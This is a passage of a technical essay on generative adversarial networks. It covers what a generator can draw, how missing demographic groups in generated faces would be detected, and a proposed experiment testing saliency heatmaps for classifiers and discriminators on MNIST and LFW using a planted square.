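The generator's later layers can make every image that the whole generator can, so if they can't draw a person in the photograph, neither can the full generator. The search for hidden values that reproduce the photograph could also fail, but it reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly, so a large difference between a real photograph and its reconstruction is more likely to come from the generator's limits. Even if the later layers can draw a hat, the full generator may not be able to, because the hat may depend on hidden values that no latent code produces.

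Bau and colleagues didn't test face generators. Their image statistics would be easy to apply to hats, glasses or hands, given a segmentation network with those labels, but much less useful for detecting missing groups of people. If dark-skinned faces made up 8% of the photographs and 1% of the generated faces, the average areas of skin, eyes and hair might hardly differ. Finding that gap requires counting the people in each group, using human raters or an attribute classifier with measured error rates.

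### A matched experiment on LFW

Neither Gauthier's paper nor the hobby project includes a classifier trained on the same photographs for comparison, so a poor heatmap could be due to the faces or to the real-or-fake score. An experiment could separate these causes by training a classifier and a discriminator with identical layers on each of MNIST and LFW, then running the same heatmap code on all four networks.

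Testing whether a method that works on digits also works on faces requires knowing which part of the image the heatmap should highlight. A researcher could put a small square at a random place in every smiling photograph and train the face classifier to recognise smiles. For the discriminator, the square would go on every real photograph, and the fakes would come from an already trained generator that never saw any squares. The digit networks would be trained the same way, with a 3 and an 8 in place of the two expressions. The researcher would then remove the square from test images to confirm that each network's score depends on it, and measure the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the square.

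| Heatmaps that find the square | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|
| both networks on digits, neither on faces | the photographs |
| the classifier on both kinds of image, the discriminator on neither | the real-or-fake score |
| all except the discriminator on faces | the two in combination |
| none | the method |

Testing with black, grey and white squares would show where multiplying by the input hides a pixel's importance. Each network should be trained with several random seeds, because the seed mattered so much in the experiments by Locatello and colleagues. On LFW, the training and test sets should contain different people, and comparing heatmaps for training and test photographs would show how much memorisation contributes.

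In a second stage, the generator could resume training against the marked photographs. It should gradually learn to draw the square, and once its squares match the real ones, an ideal discriminator's score would no longer depend on them. The square should then fade from the discriminator's heatmaps, while the classifier's heatmaps stay the same. If it remained just as bright in both, the researcher would first have to check whether the discriminator still relied on the square, by removing it and measuring the score again. If the score did not change, that would mean the heatmap was copying the photograph.
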